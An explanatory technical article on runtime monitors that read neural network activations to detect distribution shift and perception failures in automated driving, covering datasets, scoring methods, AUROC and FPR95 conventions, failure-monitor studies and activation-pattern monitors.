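# Detecting distribution shift in driving perception from neural network activations

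## What a whole-frame shift monitor does

In an automated driving system, a perception network turns a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of points measured by a laser scanner) into a description of the road. It draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, or assigns each pixel a class such as "road" or "sidewalk". Engineers train the network on labelled examples, and it works reliably only on inputs that resemble them. Scenes with thick fog or roads in another country can differ too much from those examples, but the network will still output boxes that look normal.

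The network's confidence is a poor guide to distribution shift. A detector reports only the boxes whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that the same threshold gives different detection and false-alarm rates when blur, noise or fog changes the images. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) notes that a missed pedestrian may leave no box, and so no confidence value to inspect.

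A shift monitor scores one frame at a time, where a frame is a single camera image or lidar scan. It reads activations, the numbers that a network's neurons output for a given input, from either the perception network itself or a second network that receives the same frame. The monitor raises a separate alarm when the activations no longer look like those that training frames produce. The vehicle can then ask a human to take over or carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, name these two responses for perception monitors generally.

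### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A frame is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as the general definition of out-of-distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of all street scenes, so a monitor has to work from a sample, usually the training frames.

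Covariate shift is a change in how scenes look while the object classes stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in *p(x)* but not in *p(y|x)*, where *x* is the image and *y* is its labels. A car at night is still a car, although its pixels are different. The paper's examples include a network trained on daytime images and used at night, and fog heavier than the designers expected. A blurred camera image is also covariate shift, although the fault is in the vehicle rather than the weather.

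Semantic shift occurs when kinds of object or scene appear that were absent from training. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, the label distribution *p(y)* changes because a class that never occurred in training now has some probability. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives an unseen vehicle type as the plausible example for driving. It dismisses medical and satellite images, which could in principle serve as test inputs, because no car will encounter them.

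Moving a car to another country usually introduces both. Hodge and colleagues describe a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers assumed.

Papers define "semantic shift" differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for known classes in unusual form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector's training images all came from summer. It calls an unseen class a "novelty". *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) counts unknown objects as semantic shift, as do Hodge and colleagues.

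Being out-of-distribution also differs from being outside the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a driving system is designed to operate in. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a vehicle meant for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. A monitor that compares frames with training data will therefore not flag exactly the frames that fall outside the design domain.

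### The datasets that supply the shifts

Researchers mostly create a shift by training on one public dataset and testing on another. Seven of them matter for driving monitors:

- Cityscapes holds street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded it from spring to fall, avoided heavy rain and snow, and labelled 5,000 images finely.
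- BDD100K is a set of 100,000 forty-second videos that Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, gathered from US drivers in varied weather, about half of them at night.
- KITTI comes from a single city, Karlsruhe, and its suburban scenes are less busy than those of Cityscapes.
- nuScenes consists of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from six cameras and a lidar, with labels twice a second.
- ACDC contains 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow from Switzerland, each of which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, paired with a clear daytime view of the same place.
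- The Indian Driving Dataset has about 10,000 images, many from roads without clear lanes or sidewalks, and 34 object classes, according to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024).
- Lost and Found shows real hazards on the road in surroundings that otherwise match Cityscapes.

Results on ACDC show how much a network's accuracy can fall under a shift. Sakaridis and colleagues tested HRNet, which assigns a class to every pixel. They measured mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the network and the labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over classes. After training on Cityscapes, HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, 35.3% on ACDC and 20.6% on ACDC's night images. After training on both datasets together, it scored 74.8% on ACDC, so most of the loss came from gaps in the training data and relatively little from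 fog and darkness hiding the scene. These figures are from 2021. Methods built on foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, have since brought significant progress on unfamiliar domains, according to the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025).

Yu and colleagues found a different balance with an object detector on BDD100K. They measured average precision, which summarizes how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. A detector trained on 30,000 daytime images scored 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images. But a detector trained on 30,000 non-daytime images still scored only 25.3 on non-daytime images, so most of the gap remained even when the training data matched the test. A shift monitor measures only unfamiliarity, so its designers first have to decide whether they want an alarm to mean unfamiliarity or perception failure.

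### From a camera frame to an alarm

Each Cityscapes frame measures 2048 by 1024 pixels (*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, 2026). With three colour values per pixel, a frame contains about 6.3 million numbers.

The frame first passes through the backbone, the long stack of layers that extracts visual features. Keser and Knoll study two detectors whose backbone is ResNet-50, a widely used image network with four stages. The stages output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations that show how strongly one learned pattern is present at each image position. For a full-size frame, the grids shrink from 512 by 256 positions after the first stage to 64 by 32 after the last. Early channels tend to capture fine detail, and late ones the content of the scene. The final part of the detector turns these grids into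 boxes, classes and confidences.

The monitor leaves all of that alone. While the frame passes through, it copies the activations of one or more layers. The last stage alone yields 64 × 32 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million numbers, far too many to compare directly, so the monitor averages each channel over all image positions:

$$f_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_c(i,j)$$

Here $A_c(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The result is a feature vector $f$ of 2,048 numbers that describes the whole frame.

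Next comes the shift score, a single number that is higher the less the frame resembles the training data. One of the simplest recipes in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues averages the feature vectors of all training frames into one mean vector $\bar f$, then takes the cosine of the angle between $f$ and $\bar f$. Their score is high for familiar frames, so subtracting it from 1 gives a shift score:

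$$s = 1 - \frac{f \cdot \bar f}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert \bar f\rVert}$$

For example, suppose the monitor uses two channels and the mean vector is (3, 4). An ordinary frame with the vector (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 and a shift score of 0.04. If fog hides the edges that the first channel responds to and the vector becomes (0, 5), the cosine falls to 20/25 and the score rises to 0.20. With a threshold of 0.10, only the foggy frame sets off the alarm. Engineers can choose the threshold using a calibration set of ordinary driving frames that they kept out of training.

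Each step can be done in other ways. For example, Keser and colleagues take the features from a second network, the image encoder of a foundation model, so the monitor needs no access to the inside of the driving network, which a supplier may keep secret. Running another large network requires more computation. The second network may also respond to changes that do not affect the driving network, or miss some that do.

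Lidar monitors can work the same way. Yatbaz and colleagues read activations at three points in CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in lidar scans. These points have 128, 256 and 256 channels. For each channel, they keep the standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles as well as the mean, which gives 5 × 640 = 3,200 numbers per scan. The maximum is useful because averaging can hide a strong response at one spot.

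Yatbaz and colleagues use those numbers differently, as do Keser and Knoll. Both teams feed them to a small classifier trained on labelled frames to predict whether the detector has missed an object. Their systems are therefore failure monitors, which are meant to warn when the perception output is wrong, whether or not the input is unusual.

### An alarm for the frame or a mark on the object

A whole-frame monitor gives one score per frame and does not locate the problem within the image. Another line of research marks the pixels that belong to the unknown object. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in an image given to a network trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs. One method in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) computes a separate distance from the training data at each location of a late layer, producing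 a map of scores.

Averaging makes a frame monitor much better at detecting shifts that affect the whole frame than shifts confined to a small part of it. Fog changes nearly all of the 2,048 positions in the last grid of the example above. A dog that fills a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about four of them, or 0.2% of the positions in each channel average. The dog's signal is therefore small to begin with, although its influence spreads somewhat because each position also takes in its surroundings, and a channel that reacts strongly can still move the mean.

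The two outputs also call for different reactions. A planner can steer around a marked object even if it is unidentified. A whole-frame alarm doesn't locate anything to avoid and indicates only that the camera or lidar should be trusted less for the moment, which is a reason to slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over control.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers dominate the published comparisons. Both start from a test set of ordinary and shifted frames. Suppose a monitor scores 100 of each, with this result:

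| Shift score | Ordinary frames | Shifted frames |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 35 | 15 |
| Above 0.20 | 5 | 80 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Here the shifted frames are the positives, and pairing each of the 100 shifted frames with each of the 100 ordinary frames gives 10,000 pairs. The shifted frame falls in a higher band in 8,500 pairs, and both frames fall in the same band in 1,225. The AUROC is therefore (8,500 + 1,225/2) / 10,000, or about 0.91. Random guessing would give 0.5. The calculation uses no threshold, so an engineer can't determine where to set the alarm from a good AUROC alone.

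FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. Papers disagree about which frames count as positive, and Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers don't specify this.

If ordinary frames are the positive class, the threshold must let 95 of the 100 ordinary frames pass, which puts it at 0.20. The other five set off the alarm no matter how good the monitor is. The "false positives" are the shifted frames that pass as ordinary. There are 5 + 15 = 20 of them, so FPR95, which here is the rate of missed shifts, is 20%.

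If the shifted frames are the positive class instead, the threshold has to drop to 0.10 to catch 95 of them. 40 ordinary frames (35 + 5) score above that threshold and are false positives, so FPR95 is 40% and measures the rate of false alarms. The monitor and its scores have not changed. The AUROC is also the same, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the classes.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that studies cite one another but switch between the two versions of FPR95 without explanation. They proposed marking the positive class with a subscript, ID or OOD. Papers still omit the subscript. Keser and colleagues treat ordinary frames as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), so their figures are rates of missed shifts.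 Neither version gives false alarms per hour of driving, which also depends on how often the monitor scores a frame and how long each alarm lasts.

For failure monitors, the positive class is often the detector's error. Yatbaz and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.759 at 95% recall for their best lidar monitor. When the monitor catches 95% of the scans in which the detector missed something, it also raises an alarm on about 76% of the scans in which the detector missed nothing. Under the convention of Keser and colleagues, the same figure would mean that 76% of the shifted frames raised no alarm.

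## Deciding whether an alarm should mean shift or perception failure

Unfamiliar frames are often not the ones that perception gets wrong, so which frames should set off an alarm depends on what designers want the alarm to mean. Suppose a car records 10,000 frames, 100 of them in shifted conditions, and its detector gets 5% of the ordinary frames and 50% of the shifted frames wrong. The table shows which frames would set off a perfect shift monitor and which would set off a perfect failure monitor.

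| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frame | 9,405 frames: no alarm | 495 frames: failure monitor only |
| Shifted frame | 50 frames: shift monitor only | 50 frames: both monitors |

The ideal shift monitor raises 100 alarms, half of them on frames that the detector handled correctly, and misses 495 of the 545 wrong outputs. If half of the 10,000 frames were shifted and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch 2,500 of 2,750 wrong outputs, or 91%. Shift is a good proxy for failure only where shifted frames are common and the detector does badly on them.

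### What the vehicle and its developers need

The vehicle has to react to an alarm at once. *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) pairs handover with SAE Level 3, where a driver must stay ready, and a minimum-risk manoeuvre with Level 4, where the car has to cope alone. In either case, a missed pedestrian matters equally on a familiar street and a strange one. An alarm about a strange street that the detector reads correctly causes a needless handover or stop. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) names alarm fatigue as a key problem for monitors that flag anything new, because people stop heeding alarms that are usually groundless.

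Developers want to know whether their cars are meeting conditions that the training and test data did not cover, because their accuracy figures may not hold there. Frames from a new city are useful to them even if the detector got every one right, since those frames show where to collect and label more data. Developers work over weeks and across a whole fleet, so they don't need every frame to be classified correctly. A jump in one region's alarm rate from 2% to 30% is informative even though many individual alarms are mistaken.

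### The case against shift as the target

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by whether it rejects wrong outputs, a target they call "out-of-model-scope" detection. Their examples come from image classification, where an output is either right or wrong.

Part of their argument is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing amounts. At the second level, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. Whether those images are out-of-distribution is debatable, but the network's accuracy on them can be measured. They do offer one unambiguous definition of shift, which counts a set of images as out-of-distribution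 if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Developers can use this definition by labeling a sample of fleet data and measuring the accuracy, but a vehicle can't use it to decide what to do about a single frame because it applies only to sets of images.

The rest of the argument is that even a perfect shift detector would be the wrong tool. Guérin and colleagues could simulate one because they knew which dataset each test image came from. They paired each of three ordinary datasets with nine kinds of shift and ran two networks on every pairing, giving 54 scenarios. The shifts included unknown classes, altered images, and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. When the shifted images came from unknown classes, the perfect detector's median recall of the network's errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half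 of these scenarios. For altered images and attacks, recall was lower still, and the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The shift detector's recall would probably be lower in driving than in these tests. Shifted images made up a large share of each test, but on a road where they are rare, most errors would occur on ordinary frames, as in the table above.

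The choice of target also affects which monitor scores best. In a comparison of six real monitors on the same 54 scenarios, one that encloses the training activations in boxes had the highest recall for the network's errors but not for shift. An engineer who picks a monitor from a shift-detection benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for a vehicle.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, extend the argument from wrong outputs to danger. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the pole stayed upright even though the motion was very different from anything in training. Stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did cause problems. Similarly, in driving, a detector can miss a parked car two streets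 away without any consequence.

#### Adding known errors to a distance score

One modest remedy is to fit a distance-based monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies, which takes almost no extra work. Guérin and colleagues found that one of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Fitting the box monitor without such images raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision (the share of alarms that are correct) stayed at about 0.68.

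Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA*, go further and use the errors to set the threshold. For each class, their monitor splits the training images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, and takes each image's feature vector from the second-to-last layer. It estimates how densely the vectors of the correctly classified images are packed and keeps only the most typical ones as representatives. It then measures the distances between the representatives and the distances from the representatives to the misclassified images. These two sets of distances overlap, and the threshold is the mean of the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation. For a new image, the monitor averages the distances to the representatives of the predicted class and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

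Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 tests on small-image datasets, counting an alarm as correct only if the classification was wrong. They ranked five monitors by the correlation between alarms and errors. SENA tied for the best average rank, 1.5, when the images came from unknown classes. On blurred, brightened or otherwise altered images, its average rank was 2.5, compared with 1.6 for the box monitor, and both raised many false alarms. SENA's score is a distance from familiar activations, and the recorded errors affect only the threshold, so like other shift monitors it can raise false alarms on unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly.

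### How a failure monitor learns from activations

A failure monitor can instead learn the score itself from examples of failure. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, give the basic recipe:

1. Train a detector on 60% of a driving dataset, then freeze it. They used Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, to find cars and people.
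2. Run it on another 20% of the images, which it has not seen, and compare its boxes with the labels. This gives each frame a mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the object classes.
3. Mark the frames with the lowest mAP, below a chosen percentile, as failures.
4. For every frame, record the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last backbone layer. With the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50, that makes 6,144 numbers.
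5. Train a small classifier to predict the failure mark from those numbers, and test it on the last 20% of the images.

With ResNet-50, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.846 on KITTI and 0.795 on BDD100K, compared with only 0.358 and 0.665 for the detector's average confidence. The same team also tested features from a separate network trained to recognize kinds of places, which came fairly close to the monitor at 0.823 and 0.744. This suggests that much of what the monitor detects is scene difficulty, which can also be detected from another network's features. A follow-up, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), predicts accuracy over a sliding window of frames instead of a single frame.

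Yatbaz and colleagues wanted to keep the spatial detail that such averages discard. Their camera monitor takes the full grids of the last backbone layer, sets the weakest activations to zero (the lowest 75% on BDD100K and 90% on KITTI), and feeds the result to a second image network, ResNet-18, which predicts "error" or "no error". They tested it on both datasets with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Rahman's simple statistics had the higher AUROC in three of the four combinations of detector and dataset, but Yatbaz's monitor missed fewer failures on BDD100K, for example 11% against 20% with FCOS. With a third detector, YOLOv8, Yatbaz's monitor had the higher AUROC on both datasets.

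#### What counts as a failure

The definition of failure can matter more than the design of the monitor. The camera monitor just described treats a frame as a failure if its mAP is below 0.5. For YOLOv8 on KITTI, raising that limit from 0.4 to 0.7, with nothing else changed, lowered AUROC from 0.950 to 0.638. The higher limit counts subtler errors as failures, such as missed distant objects, and also changes the balance between failure and non-failure frames.

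mAP has a further problem, which the same authors point out. It averages over everything in the frame, so one dangerous omission can disappear. In one KITTI scene Faster R-CNN overlooked a cyclist, but the frame still counted as correct.

Later monitors therefore look for missed objects directly. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) count a lidar scan as a failure if any labelled object has no predicted box that overlaps it closely. They compared activations from different depths of the detector. For CenterPoint on nuScenes, AUROC was 0.920 with the grid that enters the backbone, 0.933 with a middle layer and 0.892 with the last layer. For PointPillars, another lidar detector, the corresponding figures on KITTI were 0.842, 0.837 and 0.804. They had expected early layers to help because lidar data is sparse, and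 fewer than 1% of the activations were non-zero. Early grids are larger, so they take more computation. The monitor using the entry grid needed about 11 milliseconds per scan on a graphics processor, compared with about 2 for each of the others.

No single layer is best for all camera data. Keser and Knoll's monitor learns how much weight to give each of the four backbone stages when predicting whether Faster R-CNN has missed an object. It put half of the weight on the second stage for KITTI and two thirds on the third stage for BDD100K. Its AUROC was 0.842 on KITTI and 0.716 on BDD100K, compared with 0.793 and 0.697 for a monitor that used only the last stage. A layer that works well on one dataset may therefore be a poor choice for another, which is an early hint that these monitors are fitted closely to their training data.

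### TRIM's results on nuScenes

TRIM, the lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a more safety-relevant failure label than its predecessors. A scan is labelled a failure if CenterPoint misses a road user in the strip ahead of the car, up to 50 metres away and 5.5 metres to either side. A road user is missed if no detection of the right class has its centre within 3 metres of it. The training set had 22,507 scans, including 3,040 failures. The test set had 6,019 scans from 150 other scenes, including 918 failures (15.25%).

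The activation-based scores in the next table are computed from the five statistics per channel described earlier. The "early" and "middle" layers are the two backbone blocks, and the "late" layer comes after the network enlarges its grids again. The learned versions first compress each scan's statistics to 128 numbers. A small network then takes these numbers for the current scan, alone or with those for the three scans before it, and outputs the probability that the detector has missed something.

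| Score | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint's highest confidence, inverted | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest failure-free training scans | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| Learned, one scan, all three layers | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| Learned, one scan, early and middle layers | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| Learned, four scans, early and middle layers | 0.704 | 0.759 |

The nearest-neighbour distance is in effect a shift score, although its reference set leaves out scans on which the detector failed. It uses the same 3,200 numbers as the learned monitor in the next row, so the increase from 0.617 to 0.679 is a fair measure of what failure labels add here, a real but modest gain. Confidence does worse than chance, probably because scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects, which raises the maximum confidence.

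The choice of layers mattered about as much as the extra scans. These are the results for all seven combinations, each using four scans:

| Layers | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.661 | 0.838 |
| Middle | 0.694 | 0.805 |
| Late | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Early and middle | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| Early and late | 0.667 | 0.849 |
| Middle and late | 0.685 | 0.831 |
| All three | 0.692 | 0.827 |

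The middle layer alone does slightly better than all three layers together. This fits the earlier lidar results, in which the last layer was also the weakest of the three.

With all three layers in use, going from one scan to two, half a second apart, raised AUROC from 0.679 to 0.694, and going up to eight added only 0.003 more. The false alarm rate at 95% recall changed less regularly, from 0.826 with one scan to 0.798 with two, 0.827 with four and 0.774 with eight. When the monitor was trained to predict failures in advance, AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. This may be less impressive than it sounds, since an object that the detector misses now will often still be missed half a second later.

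#### The operating point

The best version of TRIM has an AUROC of 0.704. At 95% recall, it catches about 872 of the 918 failures, but it also raises false alarms on 3,872 (75.9%) of the other 5,101 test scans, which contain no missed object in the strip. Of its 4,744 alarms, 18% are correct, compared with 15% for alarms raised at random. The monitor would sound on 79% of all scans, and no driver could take over that often.

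Accepting more missed failures reduces false alarms, but even at 50% recall most alarms are false. The false alarm rate at that recall is 0.239, which gives 459 true and about 1,219 false alarms, so 27% of the alarms are correct. At 80% recall the rate is 0.502, and at 99% it is above 0.9 for every version of the monitor. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a low-compute supplement to other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism. The learned part takes 0.159 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, not counting the extraction of the statistics.

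The 0.933 in the 2024 lidar study doesn't mean TRIM is worse. Both used the same detector and dataset, but the older study counted missed objects all around the car, required a close overlap between boxes, and gave its monitor whole grids as input. When the monitor used summary statistics instead (the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the last layer), AUROC was 0.732.

### Predicting failures from outputs alone

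Confidence is a weak baseline, so beating it is little evidence that activations are useful. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran a harder test in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They studied the driving networks LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. For each network, they compared a shift score and two failure monitors, one trained on activations and one without access to them.

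For LaneSegNet, a frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were more than half a metre off on average. The best shift score had an AUROC of 0.729, and the best activation-based failure monitor had 0.780. A monitor that used only properties of the predicted lanes, such as length, curvature and confidence, reached 0.825.

For VAD, the main definition of failure was a path more than 2 metres from the human driver's on average, or a collision that the human avoided. The shift scores were useless for detecting these failures, at 0.500 for image features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features. The monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features scored 0.844. One that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.900, and adding the planning features did not improve it. This result calls into question monitors built on VAD's internal features, such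 as RiskMonitor, an earlier system that predicts collision risk from its planning and motion features.

A monitor that sees the planned path may have an unfair advantage when the path defines the failure. Advani and colleagues checked this using labels that depend on things the monitor can't see. For planned paths that came within a metre of another road user, both kinds of monitor were mediocre, scoring 0.705 with activations and 0.703 without. For paths that touched the edge of the road, the monitor without activations scored higher, 0.818 to 0.780.

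In one case, a high AUROC meant very little because the monitors had learned to recognize turns. They predicted when VAD would head in the wrong direction with AUROCs of up to 0.925, but such errors occur mostly in turns, and the driving command alone scored 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance.

These results are evidence against using shift scores to predict planning failure, and anyone who claims that a failure monitor needs activations should now have to demonstrate it. The results don't show that output-only monitors would work in new conditions, because the training and test data came from the same datasets.

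### Failure monitors under distribution shift

A good reply to the case against shift detection is that a learned failure monitor needs examples of failure, and engineers only have those for conditions in which they have already collected and labelled data. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), a study of image classification, supplements natural errors with artificial ones by rotating, moving and adding noise to the inputs. Engineers can't create such examples for a condition they haven't thought of. In that condition, the failure monitor is itself a network working outside its training distribution, so the absence of an alarm may not indicate that perception is working.

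In their 2024 camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues trained monitors on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, and vice versa. Their pruned-grid monitor had scored between 0.77 and 0.92 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Across datasets, the 22 combinations of detector, monitor and direction had AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.67, and ten were at or below 0.5. Some monitors gave the same answer nearly every time. For example, with FCOS and unpruned grids, the monitor trained on BDD100K missed 99.9% of the failures on KITTI. Monitors using Rahman's channel statistics did best, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.67, perhaps because these statistics contain less detail to overfit.

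Rahman and colleagues had found a milder effect with those statistics. When they trained both the detector and the monitor on BDD100K and tested on KITTI, AUROC fell to 0.696 with ResNet-18 and 0.587 with ResNet-50. When they trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, it was 0.856 and 0.825, higher than for monitors trained and tested on BDD100K. The 2024 study got only 0.53 to 0.66 from KITTI to BDD100K, and the 0.66 came from Faster R-CNN, which Rahman's team also used. The two teams defined failure differently, one by a percentile and the other by a fixed mAP, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. The disagreement is a problem for a safety case because an engineer can't predict from results on one dataset how well the monitor will work on another.

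#### Checking the detector against a foundation model

Zimmermann and colleagues try to make a failure monitor more robust by adding information from a second model. Their method, published in March 2026, predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed any person in an image. Its inputs are YOLOv8's internal features at three scales and a 768-number description of the same image from DINO, a foundation model trained on unlabelled images. Attention layers combine the three scales and add information from DINO's description. Two small networks then reduce the combined features and DINO's description to 64 numbers each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors.

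Training raises the cosine between the two lists for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for images in which it missed someone. The monitor should also raise an alarm by default if a strange image produces meaningless features in either list, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, which makes their cosine low.

It was trained and tested on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and then tested without adjustment on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Three standard shift scores were also fitted to the detector's features, using only images in which the detector missed no one.

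| Score | AUROC for missed people, ordinary photographs | AUROC, average over the six shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with DINO | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| Distance from the main directions of variation (ViM) | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| Channel correlations (GRAM) | 0.525 | 0.524 |

These results support both sides of the argument. The shift scores are almost useless for predicting failures on ordinary photographs, as Guérin and colleagues would expect, and two of the three improve when the images are unfamiliar. The learned monitor loses a good part of its accuracy under shift, as predicted in the reply, but still performs much better than the shift scores.

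Its practical benefit shrinks more than the AUROC suggests. With a threshold that rejects 5% of the safe ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. In the weather images, the most relevant shift for driving, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4% with the same threshold. Nearest-neighbour distance raised it to 68.3%. None of these images come from a driving dataset, and the method has to run a second large network, whose delay was not measured.

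The evidence better supports using a failure monitor in a vehicle that must act on single frames, provided engineers have tested the monitor on datasets other than the one it was trained on. A shift monitor is better suited to developers, but the vehicle could also use one to check the failure monitor. If a frame looks nothing like the failure monitor's training data, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that perception is working.

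## Recording which neurons switch on and off

A shift monitor needs a record of how the network responded to its training data. One of the most compact records keeps a single bit per neuron. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) used this kind of record to monitor image classifiers in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Their method relies on ReLU, a function in most image networks that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The monitor records a 1 for each neuron whose output is above zero and a 0 for every other neuron.

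The monitor reads one layer close to the output, where neurons generally represent high-level features. It works in three steps:

1. After training, run all the training images through the network again.
2. For each image that the network classifies correctly, store the layer's bits as a pattern under that image's class.
3. In operation, look up each new image's pattern under the class that the network predicts, and warn if it is not there.

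For example, a network that has no class for scooters may classify a scooter as a car. If the scooter's activation pattern differs from those of all the training cars, the monitor issues a warning.

A monitor that accepted only exact matches would warn far too often. A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns, and a few thousand training images per class can produce only a tiny fraction of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns nearly identical to a stored one.

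### The γ-comfort zone

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ, so 001 and 011 are at distance 1. The γ-comfort zone of a class contains every pattern within distance γ of a stored one:

$$Z_c^{\gamma} = \{\,p \in \{0,1\}^d : H(p,p') \le \gamma \text{ for some } p' \in Z_c^{0}\,\}$$

Here $d$ is the number of monitored neurons, $H$ is the Hamming distance, and $Z_c^0$ is the set of patterns from correctly classified training images of class $c$.

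Suppose a layer has three neurons and every training car produced the pattern 001. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only 001. With γ = 1, it also accepts the patterns that differ in one bit, which are 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2, it also accepts 111, 100 and 010, so only 110 causes a warning. With γ = 3, it accepts every pattern.

In a real layer, the stored patterns and their neighbors make up a smaller share of all possible patterns. With 40 neurons, 821 patterns lie within distance 2 of each stored pattern, so even 6,000 stored patterns would cover at most 4.9 million patterns, less than 0.001% of all possible patterns.

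Cheng and colleagues choose γ using a validation set of labelled images. They raise it step by step until an image outside the comfort zone is likely to be misclassified. They therefore tune the monitor to predict errors, although it detects unfamiliar patterns.

### Storing the patterns

A list of millions of accepted patterns would be slow to search, so the monitor keeps each comfort zone in a binary decision diagram. This is a flowchart that checks one bit at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the four patterns accepted at γ = 1 above, it works like this:

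- If the first two bits are 00, accept without checking the third.
- If they are 01 or 10, accept only if the third bit is 1.
- If they are 11, warn.

A lookup checks each neuron at most once, so enlarging the comfort zone does not lengthen the worst-case lookup. The zone is also easy to enlarge, because the diagram can ignore one bit at a time. Ignoring only the first bit of 001 gives 001 and 101. Ignoring only the second adds 011, and ignoring only the third adds 000, which completes the zone.

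The diagram's size is harder to control because it depends on the order in which the bits are checked, and finding the best order is NP-complete, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. In practice, these diagrams are limited to about 200 neurons, a tenth of the number of channels in the last stage of ResNet-50.

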